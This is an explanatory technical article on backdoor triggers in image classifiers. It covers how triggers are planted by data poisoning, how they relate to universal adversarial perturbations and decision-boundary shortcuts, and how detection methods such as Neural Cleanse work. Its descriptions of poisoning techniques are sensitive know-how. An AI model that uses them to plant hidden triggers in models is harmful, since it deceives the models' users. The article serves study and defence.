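# How backdoor triggers change the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers

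## Triggers, adversarial examples and universal perturbations

In a backdoor attack, an attacker manipulates an image classifier's training so that it assigns nearly any image containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen class, the target class. The classifier still works as its user expects on ordinary images. In an early example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a traffic-sign detector that mistook about 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same detector without a backdoor.

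A small, carefully computed change to an image can change a normally trained classifier's prediction, and some single changes do this to most images. A backdoor trigger is also a single change that works on many images, so planting one may affect the classifier's vulnerability to other changes. It may affect how small a change is enough to push images into the target class, and whether that change resembles the trigger.

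### Classifiers and the size of a change

To a computer, a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image of the same size has three values per pixel and so 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function f that turns such a list x into one score per class, and its prediction k(x) is the class with the highest score:

k(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

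Training adjusts the function's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the scores on the training images get further from the correct labels.

Every greyscale 32 by 32 image is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where regions meet. The two top scores tie there, so a tiny step across it changes the prediction. The farther an image is from the boundary, the larger the changes it can tolerate. This distance depends on the norm used to measure it, and the literature uses four norms. The table applies each one to two changes to an image, a 3 by 3 patch that brightens nine pixels by 0.5 and a faint haze that brightens every pixel by 0.03.

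| Norm | What it measures | Patch | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 9 | 1,024 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 4.5 | 30.72 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The patch is a much smaller change when measured by L0 and L1, but a larger one by L2 and L-infinity. A claim that one model needs a "smaller perturbation" than another therefore means little unless it states the norm and the scale of the pixel values. Many papers use a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies every figure except L0 by 255.

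### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because someone has altered it slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a specific class chosen in advance, which is generally harder. In both cases, the norm of the change can be at most ε, the perturbation budget.

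The usual way to compute such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget it repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

L is the loss for the correct class y. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, a pixel that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit ε in three steps. For a targeted attack, the target class replaces y and a minus sign replaces the plus, so that the loss for the target class falls.

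The resulting perturbation is specific to one image, so each new image needs a new computation with access to the model's gradients or a substitute for them.

### One perturbation for most images

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) removes that need. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes the prediction on most images x from a distribution μ. They required two things of it:

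‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

Pr[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here ξ is the perturbation budget and δ is the largest allowed share of images whose predicted label stays the same, so with δ = 0.2 the label must change on at least 80% of images. The second condition compares the new prediction with the original prediction, not the true label. The fooling rate is the share of images whose prediction changes. For a targeted UAP, the second condition becomes Pr[ k(x + v) = t ] ≥ 1 − δ, where t is the target class and x comes from the other classes.

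Their algorithm builds v up one image at a time:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If adding v already changes its prediction, skip it.
3. Otherwise find the shortest extra step Δvᵢ, measured in L2, that carries xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
4. Replace v with the projection of v + Δvᵢ onto the budget, which means the nearest vector whose norm is at most ξ.
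5. At the end of the set, compute the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the images again.

The repeated passes matter because a step that flips one image, or the projection after it, can undo the effect on an earlier one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed UAPs for six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 10,000 sample images. The L-infinity budget was 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the largest value in a typical image. On images not used in the computation, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. These networks are now old, but the comparison with random noise is still informative. On one of them, CaffeNet, a UAP with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled 10%. The gap suggests that the shortest paths from different images to the decision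 boundary point in related directions. To check this, the researchers collected those directions for many images, took the 100 that accounted for most of the variation, and drew a random vector from the space they span. It fooled nearly 38% of a new set of images.

Although the algorithm does not aim for a particular class, it moved most images into a few "dominant" classes, which the researchers suspected of occupying large regions of image space. Clean models therefore already have classes that are easier to reach than others. The algorithm also accepts any perturbation that fits the budget and does not look for the smallest. When the researchers shuffled the sample images, they got a different v each time, and any two of the five they compared were nearly perpendicular (a normalised inner product of at most 0.1). Finding out how small a UAP can be requires a different search, such as trigger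 inversion, which optimises for the smallest pattern that sends images of all classes to a given one.

### How an attacker plants a trigger

Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images, added copies that carried the trigger and the label the attacker wanted, and retrained the network. If the copies come from every class, the trigger is the only thing they have in common, so the network can lower its loss by relying on it. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the unaltered images. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tests the network only on clean images will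 not notice the backdoor.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the training set. *SoK*, a systematic comparison of backdoor attacks (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), lists published rates from 0.5% to 50%. In its own experiments, with more than 11,000 backdoored models, trigger size had more influence than the poisoning rate.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class once they carry the trigger. Excluding the target class's own images is important when there are few classes. If they were included in a balanced test set with ten classes, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

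*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) distinguishes all-to-one attacks, which send every triggered image to the same class, from all-to-all attacks, which send triggered images of class y to class y + 1. Only an all-to-one backdoor is directly analogous to a targeted universal adversarial perturbation (UAP).

Triggers come in several families, which differ in how large they are under each norm. A patch trigger, as in BadNets, overwrites a few fixed pixels, so its L0 norm is small, but its L-infinity norm is often large.

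A blended trigger spreads over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern p, either a cartoon or random noise, into each image x:

x′ = α·p + (1 − α)·x

An attacker can blend the trigger faintly into the training images and more strongly into the test images. With random noise blended at α = 0.2 in training, 115 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 face images were enough to plant a backdoor. The ASR was then 1.83% for test images blended at α = 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The ASR therefore depends on the trigger's strength as well as its presence, so it is hard to interpret unless that strength is also reported.

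WaNet's trigger slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements for a coarse grid of points (4 by 4 in their experiments), scale them to a chosen strength, interpolate smoothly between them, and take each pixel's value from the displaced position. The trigger uses the same displacements for every image. Models trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so Nguyen and Tran also applied randomly altered warps to another 20% of the training images and kept their correct labels. With 10% of the images poisoned, a model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, reached an ASR of 99.55%, with 94.15% accuracy on clean images and 93.55% on randomly warped ones.

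Image-specific triggers differ most from a fixed pattern. In Input-Aware, an earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran, a generator network produces a separate trigger for each image. A second group of training images carries triggers made for other images but keeps its correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore mismatched triggers. Abad and colleagues give a rate of 10% for each group.

A UAP adds the same vector to every image, but the change made by most of these triggers depends on the image. Blending changes an image x by α(p − x). A patch changes each pixel it covers by the difference between the new value and the old one. The change made by a warp follows the edges and textures of each image, and an image-specific trigger differs by design. The single-pixel trigger on handwritten digits is a fixed vector, but only because that corner is always dark. How well a UAP can imitate a trigger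 therefore depends partly on how much the trigger's change varies between images, whatever the model.

### Telling a trigger from a universal perturbation

An attacker finds a UAP in a model that has already been trained, but chooses a backdoor trigger before the model learns it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) calls backdoors "weaker versions of UAPs" because the attacker has to interfere with the model as well as the image. In return, the attacker can use almost any trigger, including one much smaller than a UAP. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model.

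To test for this difference, one can add the trigger to test images and measure the ASR on a clean model as a control. If the trigger works only because a model learned it, the ASR should be about the same as with no trigger. A clean ten-class model with 90.6% accuracy misclassifies 9.4% of images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model assigns about 1% of the images from other classes to any given target class, so the baseline ASR is about 1%.

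A trigger normally has some effect on a clean model too. When Gu and colleagues showed signs with the yellow square to a detector that had no backdoor, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because the square hides part of the sign. A detector that they had trained to misread such signs at random got 1.3% of them right. Chen and colleagues instead tested wrong patterns on the backdoored model and found an ASR of 0%. This shows that the model doesn't react to just any odd pattern, but it doesn't show what the right pattern would do to a clean model.

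Some published triggers achieve nearly all of their attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model, before any backdoor is planted. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) examined ADBA, an attack on knowledge distillation (the training of a small network to copy a large one) that optimises its trigger to push images towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger had an ASR of 94.41% on a clean model and 97.64% on the backdoored model, so planting the backdoor added only about three points to what was in effect a targeted universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, however, the same method produced a trigger with a clean-model ASR of only 1.18%. Clean-model ASR therefore has to be measured for each trigger and dataset, not just once for each attack method. Wang and Zhao also built their own trigger, with a cap on its clean-model ASR. On CIFAR-10 its ASR was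 4.89% before planting, somewhat above the chance level, and 99.97% after. Almost all of that trigger's success came from the backdoor training, which opened a shortcut, a short path from the regions of the other classes into the target class.

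## How a trigger reshapes the decision regions

An image and its triggered version are usually close together in image space, but a backdoored model assigns them to different classes, so the decision boundary has to pass between them. With an all-to-one backdoor, this is true of almost every image outside the target class.

### The shortcut argument

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built a method for detecting backdoors on this observation. They called the paths that triggers create "shortcuts", and their argument has five steps:

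1. The trigger sends nearly every image from the other classes to the target class.
2. The smallest universal perturbation that does the same is therefore no larger than the trigger.
3. The trigger is small, because the attacker wants to avoid detection.
4. For every other class, the smallest universal perturbation is much larger.
5. The target class therefore stands out as the one that needs an abnormally small perturbation.

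In symbols:

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(all→i), over all classes i other than t

Here δ(all→i) is the size of the smallest perturbation that sends images of all classes to class i, t is the target class, and |T| is the size of its trigger.

The first inequality follows from logic alone. The trigger is one of the perturbations that move images into the target class, so the smallest such perturbation can't be larger than the trigger. But the comparison has to use the same norm, images and success rate. If a trigger works on 97% of images and the search requires 99%, the trigger doesn't qualify and the bound no longer applies. Wang, Yao and colleagues note that a poorly trained trigger may also fail on some classes, and that an attacker may deliberately restrict the trigger to certain source classes. With a restricted trigger, the bound covers only perturbations of images from those classes.

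The second inequality, the "much smaller" step, is empirical, because the definition of a backdoor does not limit how easy the other classes are to reach. Even clean models have dominant classes, to which they assign most perturbed images, and some have natural backdoors, small patterns that act like a trigger although nobody planted one. Deciding how large a gap makes a class abnormal also takes judgement. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) applies the same argument to a network's internal activations. Its method finds a small L2 shift in the activations for each class, standardises the lengths of these shifts by their mean and standard deviation, and flags any class whose standardised length is below a dataset-dependent threshold.

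Step 3 is an assumption about the attacker, and whether it holds depends on the norm. Measured by L1, the faint haze in the earlier table is almost seven times as large as the nine-pixel patch. If both were triggers, the bound for the haze would be looser by the same factor, even though the haze is harder to notice.

The argument also compares classes within one model. It gives an upper bound on the perturbation needed for the target class of a backdoored model, but finding what the same class would need in a clean model takes a separate comparison.

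A further restriction comes from the way in which patches work. *Neural Cleanse* describes a trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays unchanged. The bound holds for changes of this form, but not strictly for a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which adds the same vector to every image. A patch changes different images by different amounts. To set a pixel to mid-grey, for example, it has to brighten a dark pixel and darken a bright one, which no single added vector can do. White triggers are an exception, because adding 1 to a pixel and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 always gives white.

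### A linear example

A model with two inputs is enough to work out the geometry by hand. Let x₁ be a feature that separates a source class from the target class, and let x₂ be the trigger pixel, which is 0 in every clean image and 1 in every triggered image. The target class wins when the score is negative. The two models are:

clean model: s = x₁

backdoored model: s = x₁ − 12·x₂

On clean images x₂ is 0, so both models give identical scores, and no clean test set can tell them apart.

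A source image with a class feature of 4 lies at the point (4, 0). For a linear model, its L2 distance to the decision boundary is the absolute score divided by the length of the score's gradient. This distance is 4/1 = 4 in the clean model and 4/√(1² + 12²) = 4/12.04, or about 0.33, in the backdoored model. The score is 4 in both models, but it falls about twelve times as steeply toward the boundary in the backdoored model, because that model is highly sensitive to a pixel that is always 0 in clean images.

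| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the source image (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Its L2 distance to the boundary | 4 | 0.33 |
| Cosine between its shortest path and the trigger | 0 | 0.997 |
| Prediction for the triggered image (4, 1) | source class | target class |
| L2 distance of the triggered image to the boundary | 4 | 0.66 |
| Shortest perturbation for all class features from 2 to 6 | 6 | 0.50 |

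The shortest path to the boundary also changes direction. In the clean model, it lowers x₁ and leaves the trigger pixel unchanged. In the backdoored model, it points along (−1, 12), almost parallel to the trigger (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.997 between them. That alignment is hard to avoid with only two inputs. A real image has thousands of other directions, so this result does not predict how closely the two would align in real networks.

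Suppose the source images have class features between 2 and 6. A universal perturbation must flip all of them, including the image at 6, which is the hardest to flip. That takes a length of 6 in the clean model and 6/12.04, or 0.50, in the backdoored one. The shortcut argument gives only an upper bound of 1, the length of the trigger. The actual length is half that because the weight of 12 is twice what the trigger needs to flip the image at 6. With a weight of 7, the trigger would still flip every image in the range, but the universal perturbation would need a length of 0.85. How much shorter than the trigger the perturbation can be therefore depends on how strongly the model has learned the trigger.

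The distances of the clean image and the triggered image from the boundary, 0.33 and 0.66, add up to just under the trigger's length. For any classifier, these two distances can add up to at most the trigger's length, which is the L2 size of the change it makes. The straight line from a clean image to its triggered version has that length and crosses the boundary, and neither image can be farther from the boundary than it is from the crossing point. So if triggered images lie deep inside the target region relative to the trigger's length, their clean counterparts must lie close to the boundary. However, the shortcut doesn't require triggered images to be farther from the boundary than clean ones. With a weight of 7, the clean image would be 0.57 from the boundary and the triggered image 0.42.

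The example depends on the trigger pixel being 0 in all clean images. If a clean source image had the values (4, 0.4), the backdoored model would score it −0.8 and misclassify it. Training on such images would push the weight down. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off for two-class problems in which the trigger adds a fixed vector. It found that a trigger of a given length is most effective in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. If clean data don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed. The paper's bounds assume that each class becomes steadily rarer away from its centre, which is a simplification for photographs, but they help explain why a single bright pixel in an always-dark corner worked so well on handwritten digits.

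Clean training images also do little to remove the shortcut once it exists. In the linear model, the loss gradient for the trigger's weight is proportional to x₂, which is 0 for clean images, so training on them leaves the weight at 12. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, using a ResNet-18 network with a BadNets trigger and CIFAR-10 images. They trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) on poisoned data, then 100 on clean data only. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. In this run, the parameter gradients for clean and triggered images were about 71 to 73 degrees apart. Their theory of why backdoors persist assumes a right angle, so it fits only approximately.

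### The flat set of triggered images

A patch trigger gives the same values to the same pixels in every image. All triggered images therefore lie in one flat set, the set of images in which those pixels have exactly those values. In the linear example this is the line x₂ = 1. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, write the set as

A·x = b, with b = A·t

where A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each pixel that the trigger covers and a 0 elsewhere, and t holds the trigger's pixel values. They call it a hyperplane. Strictly speaking, a hyperplane has just one dimension fewer than the space around it, and that is the case only for a trigger that fixes a single value. A 3 by 3 patch on a colour image fixes 27 values, so its flat set has 3,045 of the 3,072 dimensions.

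The theorem concerns an ideal attack that meets two conditions. The attack is "complete" if every input with the trigger goes to the target class, and "precise" if no other mask and pattern can send an input there from another class. Under these conditions, the flat set is the region in which the trigger works, and it is the only such flat set. The proof first shows that the set contains all images with the trigger and no others. Completeness then places the whole set inside the target region, and precision rules out any other flat set of this kind.

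Wang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks rarely meet these conditions. In fact, no ordinary network can be precise. Its scores change continuously, so if the target class clearly has the highest score on a triggered image, it still has the highest score when a trigger pixel is 0.99 instead of 1. The target region must therefore extend some distance around the flat set, and a perturbation needs to reach only the near edge of the region, which is one reason it can be smaller than the trigger. In the linear example, the trigger moves the image at x₁ = 4 to x₂ = 1, but the target region begins at x₂ = 0.33.

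To see what regions networks learn in practice, the researchers trained small ones on two-dimensional points in five clusters, one per class. The trigger set the second coordinate to 0.6 and left the first unchanged, so the ideal region was a horizontal line. The trained networks learned an imperfect target-class region around that line. At higher poisoning rates, the attack success rate rose and the learned region looked more like the ideal one. The whole two-dimensional space can be plotted, but the researchers judged the match by eye, and the data are far simpler than images.

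For image networks their evidence is less direct. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so a neuron whose input stays positive behaves linearly. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. Triggered images made the inputs to those neurons positive, but clean images did not, and neither kind of image did so in a clean model. This is consistent with a flat boundary but doesn't show where one lies. Backdoors also don't require ReLU's piecewise-linear shape, since undefended models with three smoother activation functions still reached ASRs of 99.76% or more. Wang, Zhai and colleagues suspect that trained networks operate in nearly linear ranges anyway.

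Not every trigger has such a simple geometry. The theorem covers triggers that replace pixels, but a warp doesn't set any pixel to a fixed value, so the images it produces need not lie in such a flat set. Zhang and colleagues also describe attacks with low linearity. In a composite attack, ordinary features act as the trigger when they appear together. In label-specific poisoning, the trigger works only on images from a chosen source class, and the model's response to it is close to linear only for that class.

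### Maps through three clean images

In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the decision regions of full-sized image networks on flat slices through image space. Each slice was the plane through three clean images chosen at random. They laid a grid of 100 by 100 points over the plane and coloured each point by the class the model predicted there. The method needs only the predicted labels, not the scores or the model's parameters.

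In backdoored models, the regions of the three clean images' classes were smaller than in clean models, and the target class filled much of the surrounding area. In examples on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the target class took up as much as 80% to 90% of the map, averaged over 20 planes per model.

To check this more widely, they trained 160 models for each of four combinations of dataset and network: 20 clean models and 20 for each of seven attacks. The poisoning rate was 10% by default. For every model, they computed the average share of the map that belonged to the classes of the three clean images. The table shows how well this share separates backdoored from clean models, measured by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

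| Dataset | Network | Average AUROC over seven attacks | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.892 | 0.747 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-10 | ViT-B-16 | 0.944 | 0.861 |

For BadNets triggers, the AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four cases. BPP, whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image, gave the weakest result on CIFAR-10. The effect became clearer as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 20%, as one would expect if the trigger causes it.

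Two attacks outside the main comparison behaved differently. In models with a WaNet backdoor, the clean images' classes took up more of the map than in clean models, the reverse of the usual pattern. Su and colleagues suggest that WaNet's training makes clean images more robust, which is plausible because the training includes randomly warped images with their correct labels. Their second measure, the entropy of the class shares, is low when one class dominates the map, and it did not detect the blended trigger. They think blending may not create a shortcut, but a slice that missed an existing shortcut would give much the same result.

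The planes pass through clean images and are not chosen to include the trigger. A plane covers 2 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, so if a trigger pointed in a random direction, only about 0.07% of its squared length would lie in any given plane. The maps therefore almost never show the path from a clean image to its triggered version. The target class's large area is a side effect elsewhere in image space, and Su and colleagues say only that shortcuts "may" explain it.

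Much of each map is also far from any real image. The researchers extended the axes by a factor of 5 in each direction. If that means five times the width of the box around the three images, the box fills only 1/121 of the map. Farther out, points stop being valid images because their pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1. A pixel that is 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in another reaches 2.2 at five times the distance between them. The area the target class covers also doesn't show how close it is to the images. The class could fill most of a plane and still begin far from all three images, or fill very little of it and lie just off the plane, close to each of them. The maps do establish that planting a trigger often changes a model's predictions far beyond the triggered images, in directions unrelated to the trigger.

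### Distances to the boundary

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *BURN*, measuring how far individual images are from the boundary. They tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images on each of three datasets, with seven attacks and a default poisoning rate of 10%. For each image, they approximated the nearby boundary as flat, stepped towards the nearest class, and repeated this until the prediction changed. The table gives the average L2 length of the resulting perturbation.

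| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.472 |
| BadNets | 1.116 | 0.795 | 2.417 |
| Blended | 1.227 | 0.913 | 3.391 |
| Input-Aware | 1.047 | 0.877 | 1.907 |
| Label-consistent | 2.151 | 3.693 | 4.809 |
| Low-frequency | 1.312 | 0.690 | 3.131 |
| SSBA | 0.858 | 0.631 | 3.922 |
| TrojanNN | 2.812 | 2.650 | 4.588 |

In the label-consistent attack, poisoned training images keep their correct labels. SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image, and TrojanNN uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons.

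Triggered images were, on average, 1.5 to 14 times as far from the boundary as clean ones in all 21 comparisons, though the distances of the two groups overlapped somewhat. When the researchers used distance to detect triggered images on CIFAR-100, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for SSBA to almost 1 for the label-consistent attack.

These figures measure how far a triggered image must move to leave the target region, not how far a clean image must move to enter it. For a clean image and its triggered version, these two distances can't add up to more than the trigger's length, but both can be large if the trigger is long. Some of the variation between attacks may therefore reflect differences in trigger length, which the table doesn't give.

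The classes that images entered after crossing the boundary are more informative. On CIFAR-10, between 90% and 96% of the triggered images from each class returned to their original class, while clean images scattered evenly over the other classes. The linear example suggests why, since the shortest way out of its target region runs back along the trigger, cancelling about two thirds of it. In a ten-class model the image could have ended up in any of nine classes, so a return to the original one is good evidence that the nearest exit is the shortcut. The high rate of return holds for all ten classes, but an image from the target class can't both leave that class and return to it, so the figures presumably combine models with different target classes.

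Rajabi, Asokraj and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, had already found the same difference in depth with another method. They added random Gaussian noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of six triggers on each of five datasets, and estimated the radius within which the prediction stays the same. The average radius was larger for triggered images in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with a BadNets trigger. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs, where the average was 0.239 for triggered images and 0.308 for clean ones. Several averages were exactly 0.893 with almost no spread. This appears to be the procedure's upper limit, so some of the true differences may be larger. Random noise rarely follows the shortest path to the boundary, so these radii aren't comparable with the distances in *BURN*.

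Neither study reports whether clean images are closer to the boundary in a backdoored model than in a clean one. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) made that comparison with 3,460 models, about half of them clean, and with models from a public detection challenge run by NIST, the US standards institute. They used the same kind of stepwise search to measure the average L2 distance from clean images to the nearest boundary.

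| Dataset | Clean models | All-to-one backdoor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST challenge, first round | 5.73 | 3.44 | −40% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.06 | 0.846 | −20% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.269 | 0.243 | −10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | −3% |

The distance fell in every case, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only slightly, much less than the linear example suggests. One reason is that *Odyssey* measures the distance to the nearest boundary with any class. An image of a cat may already be very close to the region for dogs, so a new path into the target class changes its nearest distance only if that path is even shorter. When the trigger instead sent each class to a different target, the average distance on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST was slightly larger than in clean models.

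A shortcut that many images share can matter even if it isn't the shortest path for any one of them. To look for shared shortcuts, Edraki and colleagues collected the shortest perturbations of many images, scaled them to equal length, and measured how much of their variation lay along each of the main directions. Beyond the first few directions, the contributions fell off faster in backdoored models, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the perturbations are more aligned. But for all-to-one backdoors, the first 100 directions together accounted for 2% less of the variation than in clean models, which suggests the opposite.

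For each model, their detector computes one perturbation from a small batch of images (40 per class), scales it to a fixed L2 length, and adds it to all the remaining validation images. It labels the model as backdoored if the model misclassifies more than half of them. The detector was correct for 98.7% of models on CIFAR-10, even though the average distance to the nearest boundary differed by only 3% between clean models and those with an all-to-one backdoor. It was correct for about 86% on MNIST and about 85% on Fashion-MNIST. Because the perturbation has a preset length and isn't aimed at any particular class, the detector can't measure the smallest perturbation that would move images into the target class.

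## Measuring the smallest universal perturbation

A search for the smallest universal perturbation has two competing goals, which are to move nearly all images into the chosen class and to keep the perturbation as small as possible. Neural Cleanse optimizes for both at once through trigger inversion. Later methods have changed either how the search works or what it measures.

### Optimising a mask and a pattern

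Wang and colleagues search over the mask m and the pattern Δ that turn an image x into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The pattern has a value for each colour channel of each pixel, while the mask has one value per pixel, which applies to all channels. A patch trigger's mask contains only zeros (untouched pixels) and ones (covered pixels), but the search also allows values in between so that it can use gradients. At a mask value of 0.3, the new pixel is 30% pattern and 70% original image.

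For a candidate target class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise the following sum over a set of clean images x:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns the target class a higher probability. The second is a weight λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values.

This is the norm of the mask, not of the change to the image. It counts the covered pixels, with partly covered pixels counted as fractions, so it isn't comparable with the L1 norm of an added perturbation. For example, a white 4 by 4 square has a mask norm of 16 even on white pixels, where it changes nothing.

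Choosing λ in advance would be difficult. If it is too small, the mask stays larger than it needs to be, and if it is too large, the mask shrinks until it no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search, aiming for a mask that works on more than 99% of the images. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, part of the published code, implemented the adjustment like this:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that only the classification loss counts.
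2. After ten successive steps with a success rate of at least 99%, set λ to a chosen starting value.
3. From then on, multiply λ by 1.5 (the default) after every ten successive steps at or above 99%. This puts more pressure on the mask to shrink.
4. After ten successive steps below 99%, divide λ by 1.5 to the power of 1.5, about 1.84, so that the mask can grow again.
5. Save the mask whenever it reaches 99% and is smaller than every earlier mask that did.
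6. Stop once λ has moved both up and down and the best norm has gone 20 steps without improving by more than 1%, or when the steps run out.

The code returns the smallest successful mask. If no mask reached a 99% success rate, it returns the last one, so a norm from this code means little without its success rate.

The search runs once for each class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, one run took 14.6 seconds on average and the full set took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping all the runs after about ten iterations and then completing only 200 of them. These were the runs for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes, which they included to estimate how much the norms usually vary.

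### An upper bound on the minimum

The norm of a working mask found by Neural Cleanse is an upper bound on the true minimum. A smaller working mask may exist, because a gradient search can settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves. A large norm may therefore mean that the class is hard to reach, or only that the search was poor.

Even the upper bound holds only for the images used in the search. A mask fitted to a few dozen images may fail on others, and a mask that worked on all images might have to be larger.

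Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that the search can fail even with a simple trigger. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four large networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, which gave eight pairs. The trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, and its attack success rate was above 99% in every backdoored model. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one pair, a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the patterns the search recovered looked less like the trigger and more like features of the target class.

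The trigger that the researchers planted in each backdoored model was a working mask of about 36 pixels, so any search that returned a larger norm had missed a known solution. This check requires knowing the trigger, so researchers can always make it on models they backdoored themselves but not on unfamiliar ones. Qiu and colleagues tested one clean and one backdoored model per pair, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the search fails.

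### The anomaly index

A mask norm of 30 might be small for one dataset and large for another. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each class with the other classes of the same model. They take the median of the norms, find how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of class i, whose norm is nᵢ, is

index = |nᵢ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

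For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index gives the distance from the median in standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose that the search returns these norms for a model with ten classes:

9, 48, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60

The median is 52.5 and the MAD is 2.5, which makes the denominator 3.71. The class with norm 9 lies 43.5 below the median and scores 11.7. The class with norm 60 lies 7.5 above the median and scores 2.02. This is over the threshold, but the method does not flag the class because only unusually small norms suggest a shortcut.

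The example also shows why the method uses the MAD, which a single extreme value barely changes. The standard deviation of the ten norms is 13.7, mostly because of the norm of 9, so that norm lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

The index measures how unusual a class's norm is within its own model, rather than how small the perturbation is. If the 9 were 44, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the index would be 8.5/3.71, or 2.3. The method would still flag the class, although its norm would be only 16% below the median. When the norms vary a lot, a class with a much smaller norm can go unflagged. With the same median but a MAD of 15, a class with norm 20 would score only 1.5, even though its norm is less than half the median. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, even a norm of 0 would not reach the threshold.

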